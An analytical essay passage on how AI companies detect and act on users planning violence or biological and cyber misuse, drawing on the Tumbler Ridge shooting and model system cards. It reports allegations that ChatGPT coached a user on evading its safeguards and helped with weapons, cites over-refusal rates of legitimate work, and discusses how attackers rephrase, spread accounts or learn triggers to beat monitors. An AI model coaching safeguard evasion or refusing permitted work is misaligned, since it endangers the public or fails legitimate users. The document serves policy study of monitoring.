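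Amman and colleagues call TRAP-18 the best validated tool of its kind. In a recent review, it had the strongest correlation with violence of the instruments tested, at 0.62, although the plausible range ran from 0.35 to 0.77. But that result comes from sorting cases whose outcomes were already known. Amman and colleagues say the field still lacks "truly prospective risk studies", in which assessors rate people first and then wait to see what happens. Meloy developed TRAP-18 and co-wrote both papers, and Guldimann and Meloy warn about bias when developers study their own instrument.

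There is less evidence on violence than on suicide, and researchers predicted suicide badly even with millions of health records. Threat assessors have an advantage over a chatbot company because they can interview the person, talk to the family and find out whether there is a gun in the house.

### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

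OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter of 26 February from its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referring an account to the police.

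OpenAI hasn't published the conversations. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, says they described scenarios involving gun violence. The Canadian Press's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises a report in the magazine *Mother Jones* that OpenAI closed the account because the user had asked about mass killings targeting a famous real shopping mall. *Mother Jones* didn't disclose its sources, and OpenAI didn't respond to The Canadian Press's requests for comment.

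If that account is right, a threat assessor might well have treated the questions as pathway behaviour, which would be enough for active management under TRAP-18. The assessor would still have had to decide whether the user was researching an attack or fantasising about one.

Who made the decision is also disputed. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral. In a lawsuit filed in California in September, the government of British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked for dozens of related claims by victims and their families to be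 dismissed, arguing that the claims belong in a Canadian court.

Van Rootselaar then used a second account. O'Leary says that OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but that the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. *Mother Jones* alleges that ChatGPT gave her tactical advice on that account and suggested how to get past its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a later *Mother Jones* report, which alleges that the chatbot joined in violent fantasies and gave practical help with weapon accessories in the months before the attack.

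### Detecting a user and deciding what to do

OpenAI's detection worked in June 2025, when its automated system flagged one account out of hundreds of millions for human review. Better recognition of warning signs would have made little difference at that point, because the reviewers had already seen the signs and judged that they fell short of the threshold.

It is harder to say whether that threshold was unreasonable. A case that fell below it ended in eight murders, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police. But outsiders don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned that summer whose owners never hurt anyone. Calling the police about all of them looks obviously right if there were five, but if there were 50,000, the police could hardly have investigated them all, and this case might have waited in a queue.

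The police may already know things about a person that the company doesn't. This is a better argument for calling them than the claim in British Columbia's lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", which nobody can know. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI based its decision on "what we could see at that time", which was a set of conversations. A company can refer a user to the police without claiming that the user will attack, only that someone with access to more information should take a look.

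Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against a lower reporting threshold. He accepts that, in hindsight, reporting would have been better than just banning the account. But he worries that low standards would expose users to police investigations "or worse" for what they wrote privately, and that the same duty would spread to emails, text messages and stored documents. He would prefer to make companies publish their standards for escalating cases and how often they report users, and to have regulators judge them on whether they follow their own process.

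According to O'Leary, OpenAI revised its referral criteria with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months" before the letter, so probably before the attack. The new criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a means and a time. O'Leary says that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it. If the revision came before February, the new criteria could have caught the account, but only if somebody had gone back to it.

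Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked OpenAI in March to revisit every message it had flagged in the past year. An opinion piece in The Tyee (2026) says Altman also offered British Columbia a review of previously flagged accounts and promised to report threats directly to the RCMP.

When OpenAI banned the first account, it also lost its best view of a user it had just judged dangerous enough to remove. A safety summary wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI can't use a note about one account to guide answers on another unless it knows that both belong to the same person.

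The second account seems to have been a detection failure as well. If *Mother Jones* is right, the account contained violent fantasies and practical weapons questions, spread over months. Safety summaries are meant to connect the two, but OpenAI didn't announce them until three months after the attack. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any flag on the second account before the shooting.

### Two hundred referrals and no results

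OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

Two hundred in a quarter is about 15 a week, whereas OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. The two figures measure different things, but the gap gives some idea of how much more selective a system has to be when a flag leads to the police rather than to a gentler answer.

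OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, and Rijo describes one of them. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian government. The man was held for 54 days, then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

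This referral may have saved a child's life, but it also shows why referrals are hard to learn from. If the police step in and no one is killed, the record looks the same whether they prevented a murder or none was going to happen. A court might convict the man of something, which would be a better label than OpenAI's suspicion, but it still wouldn't show what he would have done if the police hadn't stepped in.

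OpenAI has promised to publish more in a Community Safety Report. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, and another is expected every six months. OpenAI says the report will explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". It hasn't committed to any particular figures, including, as Rijo notes, referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. The most useful data would be how many flagged accounts reviewers dismissed, how many they referred, and what the police found.

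British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. The company is contesting the order, according to The Canadian Press in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Who benefits from being tracked

The man who was giving away his guitar might be glad, a year later, that ChatGPT remembered what he had said on Monday. He might even have agreed to it in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Contact relies on this kind of consent, since adults choose whom it should notify. Many people in a crisis want help, though not all do, and a system that offers it can appeal to the user's own interests.

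Someone planning to shoot his colleagues would not agree to a note about it, so the justification for keeping one has to be protecting the people he might hurt.

Danger to others is in one way a stronger justification for tracking than danger to the user. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others was the only good reason to coerce an adult. On that view, tracking a possible murderer without consent is easier to defend than tracking someone who may be suicidal for their own good.

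A user wrongly flagged as violent may lose her account or be visited by the police, whereas one wrongly flagged as suicidal gets a kinder answer than she needed. Tracking to protect others therefore needs better evidence than tracking to protect the user, though it needs less consent. The evidence is also worse, because a user who means to harm others may hide it.

OpenAI's rules reflect part of this difference. In its April post on community safety, OpenAI says that ChatGPT should respond to self-harm by showing crisis resources and encouraging people to contact professionals or someone they trust. Conversations about violence can lead to a ban, and those with signs of potentially serious real-world harm go to a more detailed investigation using structured criteria.

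But some people who are a danger to others are also suicidal or distressed, and some want help. Van Rootselaar killed herself after killing eight others. Guldimann and Meloy say last-resort behaviour often signals desperation or distress, and some people who have violent thoughts are frightened by them and want them to stop. If they learn that ChatGPT may report them, some who would have accepted help will keep quiet. Suicidal users may also become warier if they can't tell which kind of monitoring applies to them. OpenAI hasn't said whether safety summaries play any part in police referrals, and it should, because the answer affects how candid a sensible person would be.

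In biology and cyber, unlike with suicide, tracking risk across conversations hardly serves the user's own interest. Someone who asks how a virus attaches to a cell is no better off because ChatGPT keeps a record of the question as a possible danger. A legitimate researcher might accept monitoring in exchange for fewer refusals, but the purpose of the monitoring would not be to look after the researcher.

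### When the warning sign is a technical question

A suicidal message is often an emotional disclosure. When someone writes that they can't go on, most readers can see that this matters without special training. Very few people write this for professional reasons, as a novelist or psychiatrist might.

Signs of violence are more mixed. Fixation and identification tend to come with strong feelings, and a monitor might recognise them much as it would despair. The Swedish Defence Research Agency has built a tool that looks for some of the warning behaviours in lone actors' online writing. Pathway behaviour differs because it includes practical research that could have an innocent purpose. A question about a faulty gun part could come from a hunter. In the second Tumbler Ridge account, as *Mother Jones* describes it, the fantasies make the practical questions alarming.

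Safety summaries are well suited to cases where an emotional disclosure in one conversation changes the meaning of a technical question in another. OpenAI's October rule about warning signs in recent chats has the same structure.

Someone who asks only technical questions shows no warning signs for such a system to carry into later conversations. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because some of its October changes restrict information whether or not a user shows warning signs. It is restricting details of past mass attacks for everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is also working to apply its stricter limits on information to users it believes are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent.

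Blanket restrictions are reasonable when few people need the information. A 15-year-old can manage without practical details about weapons. But a microbiologist needs information about microbiology to do her job, and a company has to find the flaws in its software before it can fix them. In these fields, blanket restrictions would mostly affect the people who protect others. OpenAI would therefore still have to judge the user, possibly from technical questions alone.

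### Telling attackers what to avoid

Publishing the warning signs for suicide does little harm. Friends and relatives who know the signs can recognise them, and publication doesn't usually stop suicidal people from showing them, for example by giving away possessions. If a few do learn to hide the signs, many others may still get help.

An attacker who reads a list of warning signs may change his behaviour. Leakage and direct threats are the easiest to give up, because an attack doesn't depend on them. Pathway behaviour is much harder to avoid, because he has to prepare. Fixation may also be hard to suppress, because it fills the person's life.

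Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, hid his plans but not his antisemitism. Amman and colleagues write that he tried to be unremarkable and kept his plans from the few people who knew him. Much of his research was reading public web pages, including the synagogue's calendar. But he also posted 627 times in about ten months on the social network Gab, and the posts were dominated by antisemitism. Amman and colleagues found 72% of the TRAP-18 indicators when they reviewed his case afterward, though before the attack he was, in their words, "on no one's radar".

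This kind of partial concealment makes monitoring harder. As users learn what attracts attention, they are likely to drop the explicit statements first and the practical questions last. That leaves the monitor with the evidence that is hardest to tell apart from ordinary curiosity or professional work. A hacker or a person trying to make a weapon might never have had much reason to make the explicit statements.

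Test results can also go out of date. A monitor might catch 80% of dangerous users in conversations from the spring and far fewer by winter if its successes have been in the news since. Developers of suicide screening tools have to worry about patients who don't answer honestly, but they don't face people who study the tool to beat it.

This gives OpenAI a legitimate reason not to publish its exact triggers, but a much weaker reason to withhold error rates. Knowing that reviewers dismissed nine flags in ten, for example, would help people judge how far to trust the system while giving an attacker almost nothing useful. Geist's proposal that companies fully disclose their standards for escalation is harder to accept in full, because attackers could use sufficiently detailed standards to avoid escalation.

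### Careless attackers and silent patients

Many suicidal people tell no one about their suicidal thoughts, or deny them when a doctor asks, so it is easy to overstate how much more candid they are than attackers. If concealment ruled out monitoring for attackers, it would rule it out for suicide too.

Many violent people aren't careful. Just before a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University, the suspect asked ChatGPT how to switch off his gun's safety catch, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. His logs also included descriptions of mass violence and resentment of other men. Van Rootselaar's first account alarmed OpenAI's reviewers. The Brazilian farmer, if the accusation is true, talked about his plan for two months.

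We can't tell from these cases how common carelessness is, because an attacker who told ChatGPT nothing leaves no chat logs for journalists to report. The study of 111 lone-actor terrorists is better evidence because the researchers didn't choose people for what they had told a chatbot. At least 77% of the terrorists had leaked their intentions to someone. All of those cases predate the common use of chatbots, but there is no obvious reason why attackers would have become more discreet since.

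For violence, a monitor that catches only careless people can still save lives, because killing someone with a gun takes very little skill and a careless attacker can be as deadly as a careful one.

The case for tracking risk across conversations is weaker for biology and cyber than for suicide, because doing great harm in those fields has usually taken skill and patience. Such people are probably more likely to think about who might read their questions, so the users a monitor catches most easily may be the least able to carry out what they describe. A capable model could make careless people more dangerous by supplying some of the skill they lack, which is also the main reason to worry about such models. Monitoring for unskilled attackers therefore becomes more worthwhile as models can do more for them, even if skilled attackers stay hidden.

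## What do AI companies already track across conversations in biology and cyber?

OpenAI already looks at context from several conversations when it checks for cyber misuse, and it reviews whole accounts in both cyber and biology. But its public descriptions of these checks don't mention the notes it announced in May. The fullest description is in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released on 3 September 2026.

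Astra has more elaborate safeguards than earlier models because it is so good at hacking. OpenAI rates its cyber capability as Critical, the top level on the company's own scale. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In biology, the immediate worry is one level lower, at High. OpenAI's concern at that level is a novice trying to produce a known pathogen, while at Critical it is an expert trying to produce a new one. OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for models that reach Critical in biology.

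### How OpenAI checks a single conversation

Suppose a graduate student asks Astra why her experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. Astra may decline to help, because OpenAI trained it to refuse some dual-use laboratory requests. Whether or not it declines, other software also checks the conversation. A fast model called a topical classifier decides whether the content relates to biology, chemistry or cyber. Hers does, so a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares Astra's answer with a list of threats and blocks the answer if it falls into a high-risk category.

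OpenAI gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of what this stage restricts, so the student may well get nothing useful. Its cyber examples are using AI agents to search for software flaws on a large scale and combining several flaws into one attack.

Some higher-risk uses are also monitored by activation classifiers, which detect patterns in the model's internal workings while it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

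None of these checks requires knowing who the student is or what she wants. The topical classifier sorts by subject, and the reasoner assesses the answer. This is a sensible way to stop a single dangerous answer, but it does little to distinguish a virologist from a careful terrorist who asks the same question.

In OpenAI's tests of Astra's own refusals, the model scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe answers to the most severe biology requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones. It wrongly refused about 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with 1.1% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that in an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Because testers chose the requests, neither the 2.2% nor the 4.7% measures how often real biologists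 get blocked.

One layer of safeguards can make up for a weakness in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of Astra's successor, which OpenAI released in November. In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An early version rarely refused when the outside classifiers were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the outside classifiers may have been compensating for a weakness in the model's training.

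The limits also change from one release to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out only eleven weeks after Astra's release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving help they should refuse. So a question that was answered last month may be refused this month even if the user has done nothing different.

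### From messages to accounts

OpenAI's biology safeguards rely on detecting persistent misusers through their repeated requests. OpenAI expects someone trying to make a weapon to keep probing for dual-use information, and thinks that person would probably need repeated, tailored help with problems at several steps. The company therefore worries less about one bad answer getting through, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow people down.

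SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of harmful requests. At that rate, a user who keeps rephrasing a question would need roughly six attempts to get an answer. A project that needed 20 such answers would take about 117 attempts, of which about 97 would fail. Without any memory across conversations, the user would lose only time, but a system that counted failed attempts per account would have ample evidence of the pattern.

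The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. This favors OpenAI, because someone who finds a jailbreak that works will use it again and may get the later answers without any refusals. The user could also spread the attempts over several accounts. Still, repeated attempts leave a much better trail than a suicidal person usually does, and the trail doesn't depend on the user confessing to anything.

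When an account reaches certain risk thresholds in biology or cyber, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes for human review. OpenAI may act on requests for prohibited help, and also on dual-use activity that shows signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". In cyber, that pattern might be repeated attempts to chain exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or to search for flaws on a large scale. In biology, it might be repeated attempts to get practical instructions that OpenAI's policy forbids.

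Before banning an account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or cut it off from the most advanced biology or cyber abilities. The company concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" when the same work can be harmful or helpful, and that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

Tracking risk across conversations requires knowing which messages came from the same person. ChatGPT users normally have their own accounts, but many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's product, where thousands of users may share one business account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach a safety identifier to each user's traffic so that it can act against one person without affecting the others. The system card says that customers "can" include the identifier, which suggests that some don't.

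Another monitor on Astra looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than by the user, such as deleting files without being asked. Some requests that arrive through OpenAI's programming interface have no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI says that it still monitors those requests but can't connect them into a complete sequence. A misuse monitor would face the same difficulty with any requests it couldn't link.

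### What changes for a higher-risk account

For cyber accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk, Astra applies a stricter refusal setting and the monitors receive more context. OpenAI says the stricter setting disallows most of the dual-use cyber help its standard policy would permit.

OpenAI says in its safety overview that it can make the boundary more conservative for "users flagged as potentially high risk", but it doesn't name a field, which makes it easy to conflate biology and cyber. The system card is more specific and covers cyber in more detail than biology.

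| Safeguard | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier and safety reasoner | Yes | Yes |
| Account review, restrictions and bans | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter refusal boundary | Trained, for use in "high-risk scenarios" | In use for higher-risk accounts |
| More context for monitors of higher-risk users | Not stated | Yes |
| Better handling of context across conversations | Not stated | Yes |

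So tracking risk across conversations is further along in cyber than in biology. In biology, OpenAI has trained a stricter boundary, at which Astra scored 0.977 for safe answers, but the card doesn't say whether OpenAI switches it on for particular accounts. It may already do so, and the safety overview is consistent with either possibility.

A high cyber rating has a broader effect than the safety summaries about self-harm and violence that ChatGPT carries between conversations. The rating changes what the model will do across a whole category of requests, including ones unrelated to whatever caused it, while a safety summary should affect only the later answers it is relevant to.

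A safety summary helps ChatGPT answer well, whereas OpenAI says it expanded the context of its monitoring systems to catch cyber abuse by high-risk users. Astra itself might never receive the earlier conversations.

This design has a gap because OpenAI describes the expanded context only for high-risk users, whom it must first identify some other way. The user in the earlier example asked about outdated software and unattended programs a week apart. The topical classifier would label both questions as cyber, but the safety reasoner might correctly allow both answers. If OpenAI rates accounts only by how often they violate its policies, this user would never get a high rating, and OpenAI would never use the expanded context to check the two questions together.

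OpenAI says in the system card that it can act on patterns of dual-use activity as well as on forbidden requests. This is somewhat reassuring, since it implies that permitted requests can count towards an account's rating. If they count for a lot, OpenAI will rate many system administrators as higher-risk, but if they count for little, it will miss people who break an attack into harmless-looking pieces, which is the danger its own threat model describes.

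### What trusted access unlocks

Trusted access programmes give vetted users fewer restrictions for legitimate dual-use work. They also give companies another way to deal with false alarms, because harmless users can identify themselves. OpenAI's programme for cyber, Daybreak, has two tiers.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue is for most defenders. It offers OpenAI's general models with safeguards suited to defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained specially for cyber to people who have permission to do more aggressive work, such as breaking into a client's systems to find weak points.

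Organisations and individuals can both apply for a Daybreak account. OpenAI verifies their identity, limits them to approved uses, makes them sign legal attestations and monitors what they do. Since September 2026, individuals have also had to use hardware security keys, small devices that make an account harder to steal. A stolen account would give a criminal better tools and the owner's good reputation.

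The difference in what users can do is very large. The figures below come from OpenAI's tests. In them, a proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows a flaw is real, and red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with permission.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
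| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models completed all the tasks for finding, analysing and patching flaws. So a defender with standard access has a model that is able to do almost all of the proof-of-concept work but will almost never do it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

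These rates also give some idea of what help a user loses when rated higher-risk. Standard access already rules out nearly all exploit writing, so the stricter boundary can remove very little more of it. Presumably it mostly removes milder help that other users still get.

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in OpenAI's separate test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or turning ordinary access to a computer into full control. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. In one example, a user asks for a Mac program that gets past the system's password protection and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Of the four versions OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped.

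In November OpenAI added a stronger specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, initially for a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that API requests must come from approved networks by default. OpenAI also trained the model to attack only the targets a researcher has permission to attack. In a test that placed easy but forbidden targets around a hard task, GPT-6 Cyber went after a forbidden one in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

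Approved targets also make monitoring easier. If a vetted user has permission to test one bank's systems, a monitor could look for activity aimed at another bank. That is a much more factual question than an anonymous user's intent, which a monitor has to guess from the user's questions. OpenAI lists use outside an approved scope and compromised trusted accounts among the risks it plans for, but it doesn't explain how it looks for them.

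OpenAI's biology programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, has narrower eligibility than its cyber programme and is for vetted organisations. After OpenAI has checked the institution and the intended use, these organisations can get potentially dual-use answers from its main models. OpenAI continues to monitor them and still blocks the highest-risk kinds of help. Its description of the programme doesn't include completion rates like those in the cyber table.

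An independent security researcher who gets a wrong rating can verify her identity and apply to Daybreak. An independent biologist, or a student whose university hasn't joined, has no similar route, even though OpenAI lists an invitation to apply for trusted access among its responses to a flagged account. There are reasonable grounds for requiring an institution, since a university has a biosafety committee and a reputation to protect, and can vouch for what happens in its laboratories. But the requirement would make monitoring mistakes in biology hardest to correct for people who don't belong to one.

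In principle, watching for patterns could also allow looser limits for everyone. If a single answer is seldom decisive, as OpenAI argues for biology, the company could answer more individual questions and step in when a user's questions together become concerning. The graduate student would then get help with her virus. But so far, OpenAI's published measures tighten limits for users with a bad rating and require vetting for users who want looser ones.

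### How Anthropic and Google divide access

Anthropic relies on a similar mixture of safeguards and vetting, but it sells the two kinds of access as separate models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes the same arrangement for version 5.2. Organisations that want Mythos for beneficial cyber or biomedical work can apply through separate verification programmes for cyber and the life sciences. Riley reports that Anthropic rebuilt the cyber programme in October around three levels of access.

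Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in the summer to reduce false positives, while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic considered it safe to drop that many blocks, it probably had no strong reason to refuse most of the requests it had been blocking. Rating accounts by counting blocks could therefore be misleading, because an ordinary biologist could have built up a long record of them by July without doing anything wrong.

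Anthropic also bans accounts and publishes reports on misuse that its investigators have traced. These investigations are in a sense cross-session monitoring, since investigators review what an account did over days or weeks. But they need a reason to start, and a company can investigate only a small number of accounts this closely.

According to Riley, Google also gave approved cyber defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon when it launched the model in September.

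### Who counts as higher-risk?

The September documents leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI says that accounts reach "defined" thresholds and that it uses a variety of signals, but it doesn't say what the signals are or how much each one counts. It also doesn't say how many accounts it rates as higher-risk, how long a rating lasts, how often a rating is wrong, or whether users find out. If they don't, someone whose requests start failing might reasonably conclude that the new model is worse than the old one.

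OpenAI publishes results for the monitor that reads conversations, which it tested on examples that experts had checked. Those results don't show the error rate for accounts. A monitor that rarely makes a mistake about one answer could still produce wrong ratings for many people who ask thousands of questions about computer security, because each answer is another chance for a mistake.

OpenAI says it keeps some details of its safeguards private because attackers could use them. That is a good reason to hide how long a rating lasts, since an attacker who knew it lapsed after 30 days could wait 31 days. It is a much weaker reason to withhold error rates, as with violence.

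How long a rating lasts matters especially for people whose work changes. Suppose a student spends March practising for a hacking competition, where contestants break into machines the organisers have set up for them, and in October takes a job looking after a hospital's network. A safety summary about a bad week in March should have expired by then, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether a high cyber rating from March would have expired too.

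OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately intends and might interrupt legitimate work, including work that "does not appear directly related to cybersecurity". It plans to keep adjusting them. The number of harmless people they catch in the meantime depends partly on the thresholds and partly on how few of Astra's users are attackers.

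## How rare is misuse, and what does rarity do to an alarm?

Nobody knows what share of a chatbot's users are planning a biological attack or planning to break into someone else's computers. Researchers who tried to list every publicly known biological case found very few. Cyber cases are far more common, but no one has a good count of the population to compare them with. The share of users planning harm largely determines how many of a monitor's flags are right.

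### Biological attacks since 1900

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) collects twentieth-century cases involving biological agents, and a 2001 revision extended it to the end of 2000. Carus investigated 269 allegations that someone had used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in a biological agent, and confirmed 180 of them.

Of the 180 cases, 137 were threats or hoaxes, many of them false claims about anthrax. In another ten, someone showed an interest in biological agents but acquired nothing, and in 12 someone acquired an agent but didn't use it. Someone acquired an agent and used it in only 21 cases in a hundred years, 16 by criminals and five by terrorists.

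Carus could verify illnesses in only one of the five terrorist cases. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a commune in Oregon, put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to stop people voting in a local election. About 751 people became ill and around 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

More recent counts also find very few attacks. The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. According to *Going Viral*, an analysis of COVID-19's effect on the bioterrorism threat, only 38 of them (0.02%) involved biological weapons. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 for the same years. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts 123 biological events between 1990 and 2020 by people acting independently of any state, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. This number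 is higher partly because that study's database includes plans and threats. The database also leaves out purely criminal cases, so it would exclude most of the people Carus found using an agent.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that estimates of biological crimes and terrorism range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly a seventh of the world's population. If these users were typical of humanity, even the highest estimate would mean about one incident every two years among them.

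### Why the past may mislead

The number of past attacks depends on how many people wanted to attack and how many of them were able to. *Going Viral* treats the threat as a combination of intent and ability. The casebook suggests that people who wanted to attack often lacked the ability. R.I.S.E., a group in 1970s Chicago, wanted to kill most people so that the human race could start again. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists among its members and tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but Carus found no evidence that it produced either.

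If a lack of skill has kept the number of attacks down, a model that supplies some of that skill could lead to more attacks, and the increase would not be predictable from the historical record. In 2001, Carus cautioned that future patterns might differ from past ones, and expected terrorists to become more technically sophisticated.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that something like this has already happened in cyber. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A political hacker using stolen credentials, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic thinks these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

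The same report has five biological cases, but in these, working scientists used AI to speed up or write up their research. The cases don't show novices learning to do something they couldn't do before. A novice would still have to produce an agent in a laboratory and find a way to deliver it, and advice from a chatbot doesn't remove all the difficulty of either. AI could therefore increase the number of people who try by much more than the number who succeed.

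The old counts may also be too low, because most people who use a biological agent want the outbreak to look natural, and some attacks may have gone undetected. The first official account of the salad bar attack came out in 1997, 13 years after it happened. So the historical rate is a reasonable starting point for biology, but a poor basis for confident predictions about the next ten years.

### Many cyber cases and no denominator

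A single cyber operation can have more victims than the 180 biological cases Carus confirmed for a century. Anthropic describes a suspected member of the ShinyHunters criminal group who broke into one software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. A suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers.

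Anthropic says these selected cases are the most notable and novel activity it found and "aren't typical misuse." OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes individual cases. Such reports help explain how attackers work, but they can't show how common attackers are.

Counts of banned accounts look more promising as a measure of misuse. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. This increase does not necessarily mean that misuse rose sharply.

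But the bans cover every kind of policy violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The 2025 figures don't include a separate count of bans for cyber misuse. The increase could come from more misuse, better detection, stricter enforcement or a wave of automatically created accounts.

A base rate also needs a denominator, which here is the total number of users the company was checking. Anthropic's page doesn't say how many active accounts it had in the first half of 2026. It banned more than one in ten if the total was 100 million, but fewer than one in 170 if it was 2 billion. OpenAI publishes its number of weekly users but not how many accounts it rates as higher-risk for cyber.

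Even with both numbers, a company could only calculate the rate of misuse among accounts, not people. In Anthropic's biology cases, more than a dozen unrelated customers used one reseller's account. Another operator returned within days of a ban and soon had subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI says that people who misuse AI often work across several platforms and sometimes several models, so two companies might count the same person.

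The number of bans also leaves out attackers the company missed and includes some people it banned by mistake. To estimate how many attackers there were, Anthropic would need to know its sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Appeals don't establish these rates. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. But fewer than 4% of banned users appealed, and an innocent user may have opened an account with another company instead of appealing.

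### Asking, intending and being able

"The rate of misuse" could mean at least three different rates, which may differ by factors of thousands.

The largest is the share of users who ask about the subject. It is also the easiest to measure, because software can sort conversations by topic, as OpenAI's topical classifier does. In cyber these users include students, system administrators and people whose email has just been hacked.

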